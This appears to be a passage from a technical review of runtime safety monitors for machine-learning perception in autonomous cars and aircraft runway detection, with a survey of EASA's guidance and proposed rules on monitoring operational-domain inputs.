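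Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated model car in a corridor, among other settings. When five of the car's 21 lidar beams failed, the plain prediction caught 48% of the collisions, and the adaptive allowance raised this to 56%. Retraining the path predictor on its worst mistakes raised it to 94%, with 24% of alarms false. Most of the gain therefore came after the predictor had learned from the same kind of fault, so it would not be available the first time a car lost five beams. In a second simulation, on a race track with five other cars, the full method caught 98% of the collisions, but 41% of its alarms were false.

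This approach has the right target, but it assumes that the monitor knows the map, the car's state and every obstacle without error. The assumption is deliberate and is meant to separate safety monitoring from perception. However, it leaves out the main problem a perception monitor has to solve. If the camera network misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian won't be on the list of obstacles, and ρ will indicate that the car is safe until the collision.

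An aircraft is in a somewhat better position because a runway doesn't move and its coordinates are known. If the other instruments are accurate enough to check the approach cone, they could also estimate roughly where the runway should appear in the image, and a monitor could compare that estimate with the detector's box. Valentin and colleagues mention earlier work that checks whether the predicted runway corners are geometrically consistent. Such checks come closer to testing whether the detector is right than checks on brightness or entropy do. However, a vision system meant to replace satellite navigation could not depend on satellite navigation for the comparison.

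### What European guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. Under objective EXP-05, the applicant should design the system to be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". This objective combines the first two of Dario's questions. The approach cone addresses the range, and the four image statistics address the distribution.

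Further objectives are that the system should indicate how confident it is in its output, monitor whether its performance and confidence stay within specified limits, and record the results. Valentin and colleagues also read the guidance as calling for monitoring of the network's internal representation, a gap their own method is meant to fill.

Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, say that certification guidance requires monitoring environmental conditions and checking that they match the training distribution. EASA's wording is softer. EASA calls its concept paper a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and EXP-05 specifies neither a method nor an acceptable rate of false alarms. A monitor could therefore address EXP-05 and still reject too many good images to be useful.

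EASA is now developing formal rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released for comment a third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation. This includes operations where the human user is not present, so nobody on board could take over if a monitor rejected an image.

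In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) suggested questions for regulators to ask applicants, including where the boundaries of the operational domain lie, whether the evidence covers abnormal and borderline conditions, and how the applicant will detect data drift and falling performance once the system is in use.
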